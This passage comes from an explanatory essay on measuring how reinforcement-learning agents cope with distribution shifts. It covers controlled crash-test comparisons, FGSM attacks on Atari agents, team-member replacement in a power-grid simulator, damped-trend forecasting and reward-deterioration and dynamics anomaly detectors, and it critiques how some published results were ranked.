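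The proxy is more convincing when only the order of the distances matters. Birkbeck and colleagues used it to group the ten MetaWorld tasks so that similar tasks shared a policy. When the task kept changing at random, their agent succeeded in 79.7 percent of attempts, compared with 64.7 percent for a similar agent that had to learn the grouping by trial and error. Grouping similar tasks is easier than comparing the severity of a leaking wall and a faulty thermometer. To compare severity, experimenters still need to give each magnitude in its own units and measure the loss it causes.

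## Measuring the impact of a shift introduced at a known time

Suppose a heating controller receives an average reward of −20 a day until a wall starts to leak, and −45 a day afterwards. The leak may not explain the whole drop of 25, because the weather may have turned colder in the same week. The leak's causal impact is the difference between −45 and the average reward the controller would have received on the same days without the leak.

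In a real house, the owner can never observe both figures because each day happens only once. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a simulator, an experimenter can run the same days twice, once with the leak and once without. Fujimoto and colleagues base an evaluation protocol on this ability.

### A crash test for agents

Their model is the car crash test. The laboratory decides when the car hits the barrier, and here the experimenter decides when the agent meets the shift:

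1. Run a trained agent in its nominal environment up to episode $T$, recording the return of every episode.
2. Apply the shift from episode $T$ onwards and keep recording.
3. Run the same agent with the same seeds for the same number of episodes, without the shift. These runs are the control group.
4. Compare the two sets of returns after $T$.

The protocol uses ten seeds by default, and in the published experiments the shift comes halfway through. Fujimoto and colleagues record whole episodes because choosing a sensible moment within an episode requires detailed knowledge of the environment. For a heating controller, an episode could be one day. When the experimenter can't control the timing of the shift, the protocol uses forecasting instead.

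### From two differences to one

Outside a simulator, researchers often estimate the missing figure with difference-in-differences. Suppose the house next door has the same controller and no leak, and its score falls from −25 to −40 over the same weeks. Its change of −15 is an estimate of how much the leaking house's score would have changed without the leak. Subtracting this from the leaking house's actual change of −25 gives an estimated impact of −25 − (−15) = −10. This calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both houses' scores would have changed by the same amount without the leak.

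For agents, let $X(t)$ be the average return in episode $t$ over the chosen seeds. The runs with the shift form the treatment group ($G=1$) and the runs without it form the control group ($G=0$). Then

$$\mathrm{DiD} = \big\{\mathbb{E}[X(t>T) \mid G=1] - \mathbb{E}[X(t<T) \mid G=1]\big\} - \big\{\mathbb{E}[X(t>T) \mid G=0] - \mathbb{E}[X(t<T) \mid G=0]\big\}$$

What Fujimoto and colleagues call the RL fixed seed assumption simplifies this formula. It applies to a simulated, deterministic environment and has two parts:

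$$\mathbb{E}[X(t<T) \mid G=1] = \mathbb{E}[X(t<T) \mid G=0]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[X(t) \mid G=0] = \mathbb{E}[X_{U=0}(t) \mid G=1]$$

The first line means that the two groups perform identically before the shift. In the second, $U=0$ stands for "not exposed to the shift", so the control group earns what the treatment group would have earned without it. By the first line, the two averages from before $T$ cancel:

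$$\mathrm{DiD} = \mathbb{E}[X(t>T) \mid G=1] - \mathbb{E}[X(t>T) \mid G=0]$$

The second line shows that this difference is the causal impact, so the experimenter only has to subtract the control group's average return after $T$ from the treatment group's.

Fujimoto and colleagues justify the assumption by stating that an agent with a given seed takes the same action every time it reaches the same state. This claim is stronger than the derivation requires, and it is false for agents that choose their actions partly at random. An A2C agent may turn left the first time it reaches a junction and right the second. But if the experimenter restarts the program with the same seed, the agent will again turn left and then right. Because the whole run repeats, the before-shift averages cancel.

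The protocol also assumes that the agent's returns would stay flat without a shift. A flat trend makes the raw returns easier to read, but the subtraction doesn't require one. If the simulated winter gets steadily colder, both groups' returns decline together, and the difference between them still isolates the leak's effect.

The returns from before $T$ are useful for testing the software. With fixed seeds, the two groups should match in every episode up to the shift, so any gap means that the runs are not reproducible. Graphics processors can cause such gaps because some of their faster routines give slightly different results each time. Fujimoto and colleagues followed PyTorch's guidance on suppressing this variation in their agents, which were built with that library. Running the control group twice would be a further check, since the returns from the two runs should match throughout.

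Fujimoto and colleagues define $\mathbb{E}$ as the plain average over the seeds they chose, so the result is exact for those ten seeds, but ten others would give a different number. Estimating the agent's average loss over all the games it might play still requires a confidence interval across seeds.

### Random environments

Fujimoto and colleagues list non-deterministic environments as a weakness of their approach. If the simulator draws new weather on every run, no control run shows exactly what a given shifted run would have done without the shift. The average impact can still be measured by comparing a group of shifted runs with a group of control runs, just as a drug trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't.

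Let $Y_1$ be the return of a run with the shift and $Y_0$ the return of a run without it. If both kinds of run draw their weather, occupants and starting conditions from the same distributions, and the shift is the only systematic difference, then the sample averages satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0] = \mathbb{E}[Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0]$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased whether or not the runs share seeds. Sharing seeds only reduces the noise, as it does when two controllers face the same simulated winter. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 across winters, and each group has ten runs. If the two groups use unrelated winters, the standard error of the estimated impact is about 4.5. If they share winters and the correlation between a shifted run and its control is 0.9, the standard error falls to about 1.4. Unrelated winters would need 100 runs per group to match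 that.

The full difference-in-differences formula is a poor choice in a random environment without shared seeds. The same agent produces both groups, so their expected difference before $T$ is zero, and subtracting the observed difference only adds noise. If the periods before and after $T$ are equally long and the episodes are independent and equally variable, the subtraction doubles the variance. Subtraction helps in the example of the neighbour's house because two houses can differ permanently, and it removes that difference.

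Sharing a seed does not guarantee a high correlation after the shift. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that many simulations take all their random numbers from one generator, in sequence. If the vaccine simulation draws an extra number for each recipient, to decide whether the vaccine works, every later event gets a different number than in the comparison run. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), outcomes quickly lose their covariance after the first such difference, and in practice it tends to be small compared with the variances.

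A heating simulator can go wrong in the same way. Suppose cold occupants sometimes open and close doors at random, and the simulator uses one random number generator for both the doors and the weather. The leak then causes extra draws for the doors, which change the next day's weather. Each run still has a fairly sampled winter, but the two runs no longer have the same weather. Using separate generators for weather and occupants would prevent this. So would event-keyed hashing, which computes each random number from a label for the event, such as "outdoor temperature, 12 January, 2 pm", so that extra draws elsewhere do not affect it.

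The Atari tests below meet the requirement that the environment be deterministic. For one of the games, Farama Foundation's *road runner* documentation lists the probability of repeating the agent's previous action as zero in the version used in the tests, compared with 25 percent in the newer version 5. Running the protocol on version 5 would make the estimates noisier without biasing them.

### Three plots of one comparison

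Fujimoto and colleagues display the results in three panels, a layout taken from a 2015 paper by Kay Brodersen and colleagues on estimating the effect of an intervention from a time series. Brodersen's team had to use a statistical model to predict what would have happened without the intervention, whereas the RL protocol uses a control group.

The top panel shows the returns of both groups. The middle panel shows the pointwise impact, which is the difference between them in each episode:

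$$\Delta(t) = X(t \mid G=1) - X(t \mid G=0)$$

The bottom panel adds up these differences from the start of the shift:

$$C(t) = \sum_{k=T}^{t} \Delta(k)$$

If a shift immediately and permanently lowers an agent's return from 20 to 12, the pointwise plot drops to −8 and stays there, while the cumulative plot falls by 8 per episode and reaches −400 after 50 episodes. If the agent instead recovers later, the pointwise plot returns to zero and the cumulative plot levels off below zero.

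Smoothing can make a sudden drop in the top panel look like gradual deterioration. Fujimoto and colleagues plot a rolling mean of the returns. A rolling mean over 25 episodes, for example, would turn an instant drop into a slope 25 episodes long.

If a frozen agent has no memory and the game restarts each episode, the order of the episodes doesn't affect the average loss. The pointwise plot should then be flat after $T$ apart from noise, and the cumulative plot should be a straight line whose slope is the average loss. Reporting that average with a confidence interval would give the same information. The plots are more useful when something carries over between episodes, such as heat stored in walls or the weights of an agent that is still learning.

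### An attack built from the agent's own network

For the shift in their Atari tests, Fujimoto and colleagues alter the image that the agent receives. They use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced as a quick way to fool image classifiers:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. $J$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ to raise the loss.

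A linear function shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. If the output is $w^\top x$, changing every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Atari agents typically receive four consecutive frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, each pixel shifts the output by 0.00001, but together they shift it by about 0.28. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, since about half the pixels would shift the output the wrong way. The 2014 paper argues that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the method to work.

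A game has no correct label for each frame. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the policy's own preferred action $a^*$ as the correct one, so that the loss becomes

$$J = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x)$$

The attack then makes the agent less likely to take the action it was about to take. This hurts the agent if that action was good, may have no effect if another action is just as good, and can help if the original action was bad.

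Altering the image is an observation shift in the terms of Wibowo and colleagues. Unusually, the shift depends on the agent. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, and FGSM uses that gradient to fit the perturbation to the network's weak points. Two agents attacked on the same frame at the same $\epsilon$ therefore receive different images.

An experimenter could give both agents the same altered images by computing the attack from a third network. Huang and colleagues found that attacks computed from one policy also reduced the performance of other policies, including those trained with different algorithms, though usually by less. The attacks did more harm when both policies were trained with the same algorithm, so to compare A2C with PPO, the third network should be trained with neither.

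### Nine Atari games

Fujimoto and colleagues tested A2C and PPO on nine games: Asteroids, Beam Rider, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Qbert, Road Runner, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used pretrained agents from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection. Each agent played 100 games, and the attack altered the images from the 50th game onward. They ran this with ten seeds and several values of $\epsilon$.

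Each life in a game counts as an episode, because a running score that resets when a game ends would put artificial drops in the plots. Pong has one life per game, so its plots cover 100 episodes. Qbert has four lives, so its plots cover 400 episodes, with the attack starting at episode 200.

Performance generally fell as $\epsilon$ rose, and it differed clearly from the control runs once $\epsilon$ reached 0.5. After the attack began, PPO usually did as badly as A2C or worse. In Qbert and Space Invaders, PPO's cumulative loss was much larger than A2C's at the strongest attack settings. In Asteroids and Road Runner, A2C's cumulative impact stayed flat or rose slightly. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the downloaded A2C agents are more robust to a constant attack than the PPO agents.

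They call the results in Asteroids and Road Runner strange. These A2C agents may have played so poorly that their preferred moves were little better than the alternatives, leaving the attack little room to lower their scores. Chance may also have contributed. In Road Runner, luring the coyote under a truck earns 1,000 points and eating a pile of birdseed earns 100, so a few lucky collisions could raise the score slightly.

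### An attack strength of 0.5

Fujimoto and colleagues ran the attack with Torchattacks, a software library whose FGSM code takes pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and clips results to that range. The value 0.5 is therefore half of the full brightness range, or about 128 of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image. It is about 16 times the library's default of 8/255.

An attack that can change each pixel's value by up to $\epsilon$ can make any two pixels identical if they differ by no more than $2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, that includes a black pixel and a white one. The attack could therefore turn Pong's ball the same grey as the background, and no human or machine could be expected to return an invisible ball. A large loss at that strength is weak evidence that the agent overfitted to its training environment, although Fujimoto and colleagues interpret some of PPO's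 losses that way.

Huang and colleagues used the same scale of 0 to 1 and found that an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut an agent's return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, so the change would disappear if a camera or file format rounded the image to whole levels. They trained agents with A3C, TRPO and DQN on four games, including three of the nine in the later tests (Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). Surprisingly, these agents often lost half their return at 0.001, while those in the later tests showed clear losses only from 0.5, which is 500 times as large.

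The agents could differ in sensitivity, or the two teams could have scaled the images or built the attacks differently. Until someone finds the cause, 0.5 is not a safe estimate of how much tampering A2C and PPO can tolerate. A third group of runs with random noise of the same size would be useful. If noise at 0.5 does as much damage as FGSM, the agents are failing because the picture is unreadable, and the damage is not evidence that they are especially vulnerable to attacks. Agents that withstand FGSM may still fail under stronger attacks.

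### Ten seeds and one agent

The ten seeds in the Atari tests appear to be evaluation seeds, because the collection has only one agent for each game and algorithm, and that agent was fully trained before the experiment began.

The seeds therefore show how much one agent's games vary, the subject of *Let's Play Again* (2019), but not how much agents from the same algorithm differ. With $K$ trained agents per algorithm and $M$ matched pairs of runs for each agent, the variance of the average impact is

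$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{KM}$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of the true impact between agents and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation between pairs of runs of one agent. Suppose $\sigma_A$ is 20 and $\sigma_E$ is 30. One agent with 1,000 pairs of runs gives a standard error of 20 for the algorithm's average. Ten agents with a single pair each give 11, with a hundredth of the testing (though ten times the training).

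One recent example suggests that how much robustness varies between training runs depends on the measure. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports results for three seeds of one training method, for agents crossing a grid while an attacker alters what they observe. The average success rate under attack was nearly the same for all three seeds (94.6, 95.1 and 94.6 percent), but the rates in the worst attacked condition were 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 percent. Someone who trained only one set of agents would have estimated the average accurately but could have misjudged the worst case by more than 10 points.

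Huang and colleagues trained five policies per game and algorithm and tested up to three of them, running ten episodes for each result. Testing several policies is better than testing one, but they kept only those that scored within 80 percent of the maximum, and for A3C on Seaquest just one qualified. Their results therefore describe the better agents that each algorithm produces.

The Atari comparison has some replication, because each of the nine games has its own A2C agent and its own PPO agent. Fujimoto and colleagues report only that A2C generally had the smaller loss. A smaller loss in all nine games would be stronger evidence, because if the algorithms were equally robust and the games independent, the same algorithm would win all nine in only 1 of 256 experiments on average. Even that result would reflect the agents' settings as well as the algorithms. The model cards for Qbert,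 for instance, list different numbers of parallel games and different weights on the critic's loss. Most importantly, the scoring rule introduces the same bias into all nine comparisons.

### A ranking that favours weak agents

Under the protocol, algorithm A performs better than algorithm B in the presence of a shift if A's cumulative impact is higher at the end of the experiment. An agent that starts with a low score has less to lose, so this rule favours it:

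| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return without the shift | 20 | 10 |
| Average return with the shift | 12 | 9 |
| Impact per episode | −8 | −1 |
| Cumulative impact over 50 episodes | −400 | −50 |
| Share of return lost | 40% | 10% |

The rule ranks B first, even though A scores higher with and without the shift and is therefore the better choice however often the shift occurs. In the extreme case, a Pong agent that never moved would lose every point before and after the attack. Its cumulative impact would be zero, so the rule would rank it above any skilled agent that the attack harmed at all.

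Qbert shows how large this bias can be. The downloadable PPO agent averages about 15,540 points per game (Stable Baselines3, *PPO Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4*), and the A2C agent averages about 3,750 (Stable Baselines3, *A2C Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4*). Qbert scores can't fall below zero, so A2C can lose at most 3,750 points per game. If an attack cut PPO's score by 30 percent, PPO would lose about 4,660 points. A ranking by points lost would place it below an A2C agent that scored zero, even though PPO would still score almost three times as much as A2C does without an attack.

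The bias has the same direction in all nine games, because the PPO agents outscore the A2C agents on each one in the collection's own benchmark. Fujimoto and colleagues mention this benchmark when they discuss their forecasts, where PPO looks better, but they do not adjust the impact ranking for it. If PPO and A2C each lost 40 percent of their score under attack, the pattern of cumulative losses would be nearly the same, with PPO appearing less robust almost everywhere. The published ranking therefore doesn't establish that A2C is more robust, even for the downloaded agents.

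Dividing the loss by the original score helps, but B still comes first in the table on the share of return lost, and percentages depend on where the scale starts. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so a fall from 20 to 10 is a loss of half on the original scale but about a quarter (from 41 to 31) if the scale is shifted to start at zero.

For choosing an agent, the more useful figures are the two average returns, combined according to how often the user expects the shift. If it affects a fraction $p$ of episodes, the expected return per episode is

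$$(1-p)\,J_{\text{without}} + p\,J_{\text{with}}$$

For agents A and B this gives $20 - 8p$ and $10 - p$, so A is better for every $p$ from 0 to 1. If the shift had lowered A's return to 5, B would be better whenever more than about 71 percent of episodes were affected. The cumulative impact still shows how much an agent depends on the thing that changed, which is useful to someone trying to repair the agent.

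### Replacing members of a team

The protocol can measure any shift that an experimenter can switch on. In their second set of tests, Fujimoto and colleagues changed the members of a team. They used PowerGridworld, a simulator of electrical power systems, in which five PPO agents controlled buildings that share a power connection. Each agent has its own reward, but all five receive a penalty if the voltage at the shared connection goes outside the limit set by a technical standard.

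Halfway through the test, the experimenters replaced one, two or three of the agents. Some of the replacements came from a second team of five, which had trained separately and reached a similar score. Others had no training. Replacing one or two agents with trained replacements had little effect on the team's performance, but replacing three made it fall sharply. A single untrained replacement lowered performance more than three trained ones did.

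Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that in this environment a team is robust when trained outsiders replace a minority of its members, but much less so when they replace a majority. Their own result makes this doubtful as a general rule. A team with three outsiders and two original members is also the outsiders' team with two of its five members replaced, and it scored far lower than the outsiders' full team did. So if each outsider controlled the same building as it had in its own team, the rule holds for the original team but not for the outsiders' team.

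If all five agents were replaced, the second team would be back together, so by the same reasoning the score should return to about its original level. The loss therefore can't simply grow with the number of outsiders. It seems to depend on whether the agents' habits fit together, and which agents are mixed may matter more than how many.

There are five ways to replace one agent, ten ways to replace two and ten ways to replace three. Testing all 25 combinations would show whether the third replacement was harmful because it gave newcomers a majority or because the agent it removed had an important role, such as holding down the voltage when the others drew more power. The experiment also used only two trained teams, from training seeds 0 and 1. The ten seeds in the plots again capture variation between test runs, and we would need several more trained teams to learn how PPO teams generally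 respond to newcomers.

Replacing a trained agent with an untrained one can lower the team's score in three ways. The untrained agent controls its own building badly, it may push the voltage outside the limit and trigger the shared penalty, and the other four agents may respond badly to conditions they never met in training. Only the third is a failure of the trained agents' robustness. Recording each building's own reward separately from the shared penalty would isolate the loss in the untrained agent's building. To separate the other two, an experimenter could replay the untrained agent's recorded power use alongside four agents trained to deal with it, and measure how much of the remaining loss they avoid.

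## Forecasting and monitoring performance when shifts come unannounced

A landlord can't schedule a leak in an occupied house or run the same house without the leak for comparison, but does have a log of the controller's past rewards and sensor readings. Software can use this log to forecast how the controller will perform, or to raise an alarm when the rewards or readings stop looking normal.

### Extending the log with Holt's method

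Fujimoto and colleagues propose forecasting an agent's returns when the experimenter can't control when a shift occurs. The experimenter logs the agent's returns while shifts occur at random and extrapolates them over the next 100 episodes. In the Atari tests, a random number determines whether the FGSM attack alters an image. In PowerGridworld, the experimenters replace team members after a random number of steps.

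The extrapolation uses Holt's linear damped trend method. This tracks a level $\ell_t$, which is a smoothed estimate of the current return, and a slope $b_t$, the estimated change per episode:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = \ell_t + b_t \sum_{i=1}^{h} \phi^{i}$$

Here $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ is the forecast made after episode $t$ for $h$ episodes later. The damping parameter $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the slope a little more with each step into the future. When a new return $y_t$ arrives, the method compares it with the previous forecast and uses the error, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_{t|t-1}$, to correct both estimates:

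$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \phi\, b_{t-1} + \alpha\, e_t$$

$$b_t = \phi\, b_{t-1} + \alpha \beta^{*} e_t$$

The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta^{*}$, both from 0 to 1, set how strongly the error changes the level and the slope.

Suppose the level is 15, the slope is −0.5 and the damping is 0.9. The forecast for the next episode is 15 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 14.55. For ten episodes ahead, the first ten powers of 0.9 add up to about 5.86, so the forecast is 15 − 0.5 × 5.86, or about 12.07. Further ahead, the sum approaches 9, so the forecast levels off at 10.5.

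Suppose the next return is 10.55, four points below the forecast, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta^{*} = 0.1$. The level becomes 14.55 − 0.2 × 4 = 13.75, and the slope becomes −0.45 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = −0.53. That one bad episode lowers the long-run forecast from 10.5 to about 9.

Each forecast comes with a 99 percent prediction interval, which is a range for a value that can be observed later. *Forecast Combination* (freerangestats.info, 2016) contrasts this with a confidence interval, which is a range for a parameter that can't be observed directly. Under the protocol, one algorithm does significantly better than another if its forecast is higher and the two prediction intervals do not overlap.

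### Why PPO can lose more and still have the higher forecast

In the random attacks on Atari agents, PPO's forecasts were higher than A2C's, but the intervals overlapped in every game except Pong. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that PPO did better, though the difference was significant only in Pong. A2C had appeared more robust in the controlled test.

These results are compatible because the controlled test ranks agents by how many points they lose, while the forecast ranks them by how many they score. The PPO agents started from higher scores than the A2C agents, so they could lose more points and still score higher, like agent A in the earlier example.

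Another difference is that the controlled attack altered every image once it began, while the random attack left some intact. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that PPO agents recover by choosing better actions when they see an unaltered image. If so, a frozen policy would be recovering within a game without adapting. An experimenter could measure how much this contributes by applying the random attacks to one group of runs and comparing them with a control group.

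The forecast is the more useful of the two rankings for choosing an agent, because it estimates the score the agent will get. It can't show how much the attacks lowered a score, because the observational protocol has no unattacked runs for comparison.

### A decline that has to level off

Fujimoto and colleagues chose a damped trend because it discourages forecasts that rise forever. The equations treat rises and declines alike, so damping also prevents forecasts from declining forever. The textbook section *7.2 Trend methods* says that forecasters usually keep $\phi$ between 0.8 and 0.98. The table shows how this range affects a forecast with a level of 15 and a slope of −0.5.

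| Damping $\phi$ | Forecast 10 episodes ahead | Forecast 100 episodes ahead | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.98 | 10.5 | −6.2 | −9.5 |
| 1 (no damping) | 10.0 | −35.0 | None |

The forecast for 100 episodes ahead varies by 19 points across the usual range of damping values. Two algorithms with the same level and slope could therefore get very different forecasts if the software fitted a different damping value to each.

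Fitting $\phi$ to the data reduces the problem when a decline is steady. According to *Damped trend Modelling*, a strong, consistent trend should give a value near 1, while very noisy data or an erratic trend should give a lower one. RL returns are often very noisy, so the method may forecast that a slow decline will soon stop. This could happen if a heating controller's performance falls as a filter clogs while the weather makes its daily returns fluctuate.

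Some levelling off is realistic, since a Pong score can't fall below −21. Where the forecast should level off depends on the game and the fault, and Holt's method doesn't account for either.

The forecast for the Atari tests probably should not have a slope. The agents were frozen, so if the probability of an attack stayed the same throughout, any slope fitted to the log would be mostly noise. The average of all the logged returns would be a simpler and probably more accurate forecast.

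### What the intervals can and cannot show

Two agents' prediction intervals can overlap even when their average returns differ, so checking for overlap does not test for a difference in averages. Suppose two agents average 20 and 14 over 1,000 independent episodes each, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the difference is about 0.45, so a difference of 6 is overwhelming evidence that the first agent is better on average. But the 99 percent prediction intervals, about −6 to 46 and −12 to 40, overlap almost completely. More data would not separate them, because individual returns would remain just as variable. PPO's lead outside Pong may therefore be real, even though Fujimoto and colleagues call it not significant.

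Accurate intervals that do not overlap are much stronger evidence than a difference in averages. If both agents' returns are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their 99 percent intervals separate only when the averages are more than 5.15 standard deviations apart. The weaker agent would then outscore the stronger one in fewer than one in 7,000 pairs of episodes. The result in Pong would therefore be impressive if the intervals were wide enough.

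The protocol averages each episode's performance over ten seeds, so an interval fitted to those averages is a range for the next ten-run average. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of a single run's return is about 3.2 times as large ($\sqrt{10}$), so a landlord with one controller needs a wider range.

Smoothing could have a larger effect. The Atari plots show a 25-episode rolling mean followed by the forecast, and Fujimoto and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the forecast to the rolling mean or to the unsmoothed returns. Suppose the unsmoothed returns are independent with a standard deviation of 10. The interval for the next return should then be about ±26. Consecutive rolling means share 24 of their 25 episodes, so the change from one to the next has a standard deviation of only about 0.57. A method that forecasts the next rolling mean from the last would give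 an interval of about ±1.5, which is 18 times too narrow for an actual return. If the errors accumulated independently, the interval would widen to about ±15 after 100 episodes, which is still too narrow. Until someone repeats the analysis on the unsmoothed returns, it isn't clear that PPO's lead in Pong meets the protocol's standard.

Even intervals fitted to the right data tend to be too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that 95 percent intervals from exponential smoothing, the family that includes Holt's method, may contain only 71 to 87 percent of later observations. These intervals leave out some sources of uncertainty, which can include the parameter estimates and the choice of model. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that forecasts are often less accurate on new data than their fit to past data suggests.

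Fujimoto and colleagues use 99 percent intervals for this reason, but these may still be too narrow. If the errors are normally distributed, a 99 percent interval is 1.31 times as wide as a 95 percent one. If intervals that contain 71 to 87 percent of observations were widened by that factor, they would contain about 84 to 95 percent.

A narrow interval is a good sign only if the forecast is high. The protocol treats narrowness as a sign of robustness, and describes the ideal agent as having the highest trend line and the smallest interval. In Breakout, however, PPO's interval shrank under stronger attacks because the agent had fewer high scores. A Pong agent that lost every game 21–0 would have an interval of zero width.

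In a simulator, the experimenter can check a forecast interval by running the next 100 episodes and counting how many returns fall inside it, though the forecast is then no longer needed. In a real house, the owner can fit the forecasting method to the first part of the log and test it on the rest.

That check covers only the kinds of shift in the log. If a controller's log runs from September to November, the forecast for the next 100 days extends into the coldest part of winter, which the log does not cover. If the log contains small sensor errors but no leaks, the forecast describes a future without leaks too. More episodes of the same kind do not help, so it is useful to pair a forecast with a monitor that can detect new problems.

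### An alarm for falling rewards

The simplest monitor compares recent average returns with past ones. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that this wastes information, because some parts of an episode are much noisier than others. They treat the rewards in an episode as a list, $X = (X_1, \dots, X_T)$, and use a log of normal episodes to estimate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each reward varies and how the rewards vary together. Their statistic is a weighted sum:

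$$s(X) = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula divides each reward by its variance and adds the results, so noisier rewards count for less. An alarm goes off when $s$ falls below a threshold.

Suppose a heating controller gets one reward for the night, with a variance of 1, and one for the day, when people cook and open windows, with a variance of 100. The two are independent, and a fault lowers both by 1. The plain total falls by 2, a fifth of its standard deviation of about 10. If each reward is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the sum falls by 1.01, about one standard deviation. Detecting the fault equally well with the plain total would take about 25 times as many days.

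Greenberg and Mannor prove that their weighted test is at least as powerful as any other test with the same false-alarm rate if the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers all of them equally. Without normality, it is still at least as powerful as the plain average over a long enough series. For faults that affect only part of an episode, they add a partial test that sums only the lowest weighted values, which were the lowest 90 percent in their experiments.

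Another difficulty is that repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. For HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the software checked for a fault 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time using both a short and a long stretch of recent data, for a total of 4,000 checks. If each check had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm would be practically certain.

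Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold with a version of the bootstrap. The software draws whole episodes at random from the normal log, joins them into an artificial run, performs all the checks and records the most alarming result. After many repetitions, it sets the threshold so that only 5 percent of the artificial runs cross it. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one.

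The researchers trained one A2C agent each for HalfCheetah, Pendulum (balancing a pole) and Humanoid (walking), and recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 normal episodes per task. They then changed the physics, added noise or raised the penalty for using the motors, with 100 test runs per change. In runs without a change, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5 percent. The new tests detected the higher motor penalty in every run in all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. In Pendulum, a monitor based on the plain average failed to detect the increase even when the penalty was three times its normal level.

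Pendulum also shows the risks of the weighting. The variance of the reward at some steps was up to 100,000 times that at others, so a few low-variance steps dominated the statistic. When the experimenters shortened the pole, rewards at those steps fell and the alarm went off, even though the average reward had risen. When they lengthened it, some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, which made the weighted test unreliable. The partial test couldn't overcome the extreme weights either. Running the partial test alongside the plain average and a standard multivariate test (Hotelling's) gave reasonable results in every scenario.

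A landlord would find two of the method's requirements hard to meet. Greenberg and Mannor report that 300 normal episodes gave reasonable results for HalfCheetah, but if each episode is a day, collecting that many would take most of a year. The method also assumes that normal episodes are independent and come from the same distribution, but cold days tend to follow cold days, and January differs from May. A threshold set on shuffled days would probably cause too many alarms in a long cold spell. Comparing each reward with the usual reward in similar weather could reduce the problem.

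If those requirements were met, the false-alarm rate would be tolerable. A 5 percent chance of a false alarm every 30 days means about 0.6 false alarms a year. If a real fault occurs once a year and the monitor always catches it, more than a third of its alarms will still be false.

### Watching the dynamics instead

An alarm based on rewards goes off only after performance has begun to drop. A monitor that tracks how the environment responds to the agent might give an earlier warning. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a benchmark for this from seven control tasks, with 10,000 normal runs per task and 1,000 for each of eight anomalies. Four anomalies affected the sensors and four affected the dynamics, such as wind or stronger gravity. They avoided changes that would make the agent crash at once, because a crash is easy to detect and the alarm would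 come too late.

Their main detector is a neural network with a memory that learns from normal runs to predict the next observation. It produces a range of possible predictions, and the anomaly score is their average distance from the actual observation. A procedure called CUSUM adds up how far the scores exceed a reference value and raises an alarm when the total gets too high.

A common measure of how well anomaly scores work is the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUC across the main detector and three alternatives was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor anomalies and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics, depending on the task. Slow sensor drift was easier to detect when the network predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead, because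 small errors had time to build up. Predicting that far ahead also delays the alarm by at least that many steps.

The alarms came about five to seven steps after the change on average, but 9 to 18 percent of the steps in the normal part of the runs also triggered an alarm. At a rate of 10 percent, a detector monitoring a heating controller that acts every 15 minutes would raise about ten false alarms a day. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, 18 percent of normal steps triggered an alarm, and the average delay was 6.5 to 6.8 steps. Random alarms at that rate would take 5.6 steps on average. The comparison is rough because real false alarms tend to come in clusters, but a short delay is little evidence that a detector works when it raises alarms so often. Danesh and Fern say the false-alarm rate must improve by orders of magnitude.

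Another approach measures the uncertainty of the agent's own network. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compares three ways to do this. One trains several networks and uses their disagreement as an anomaly score, and the other two randomly switch off parts of a single network. The paper tests them by changing the physics of CartPole and Pendulum and corrupting the images in Pong.

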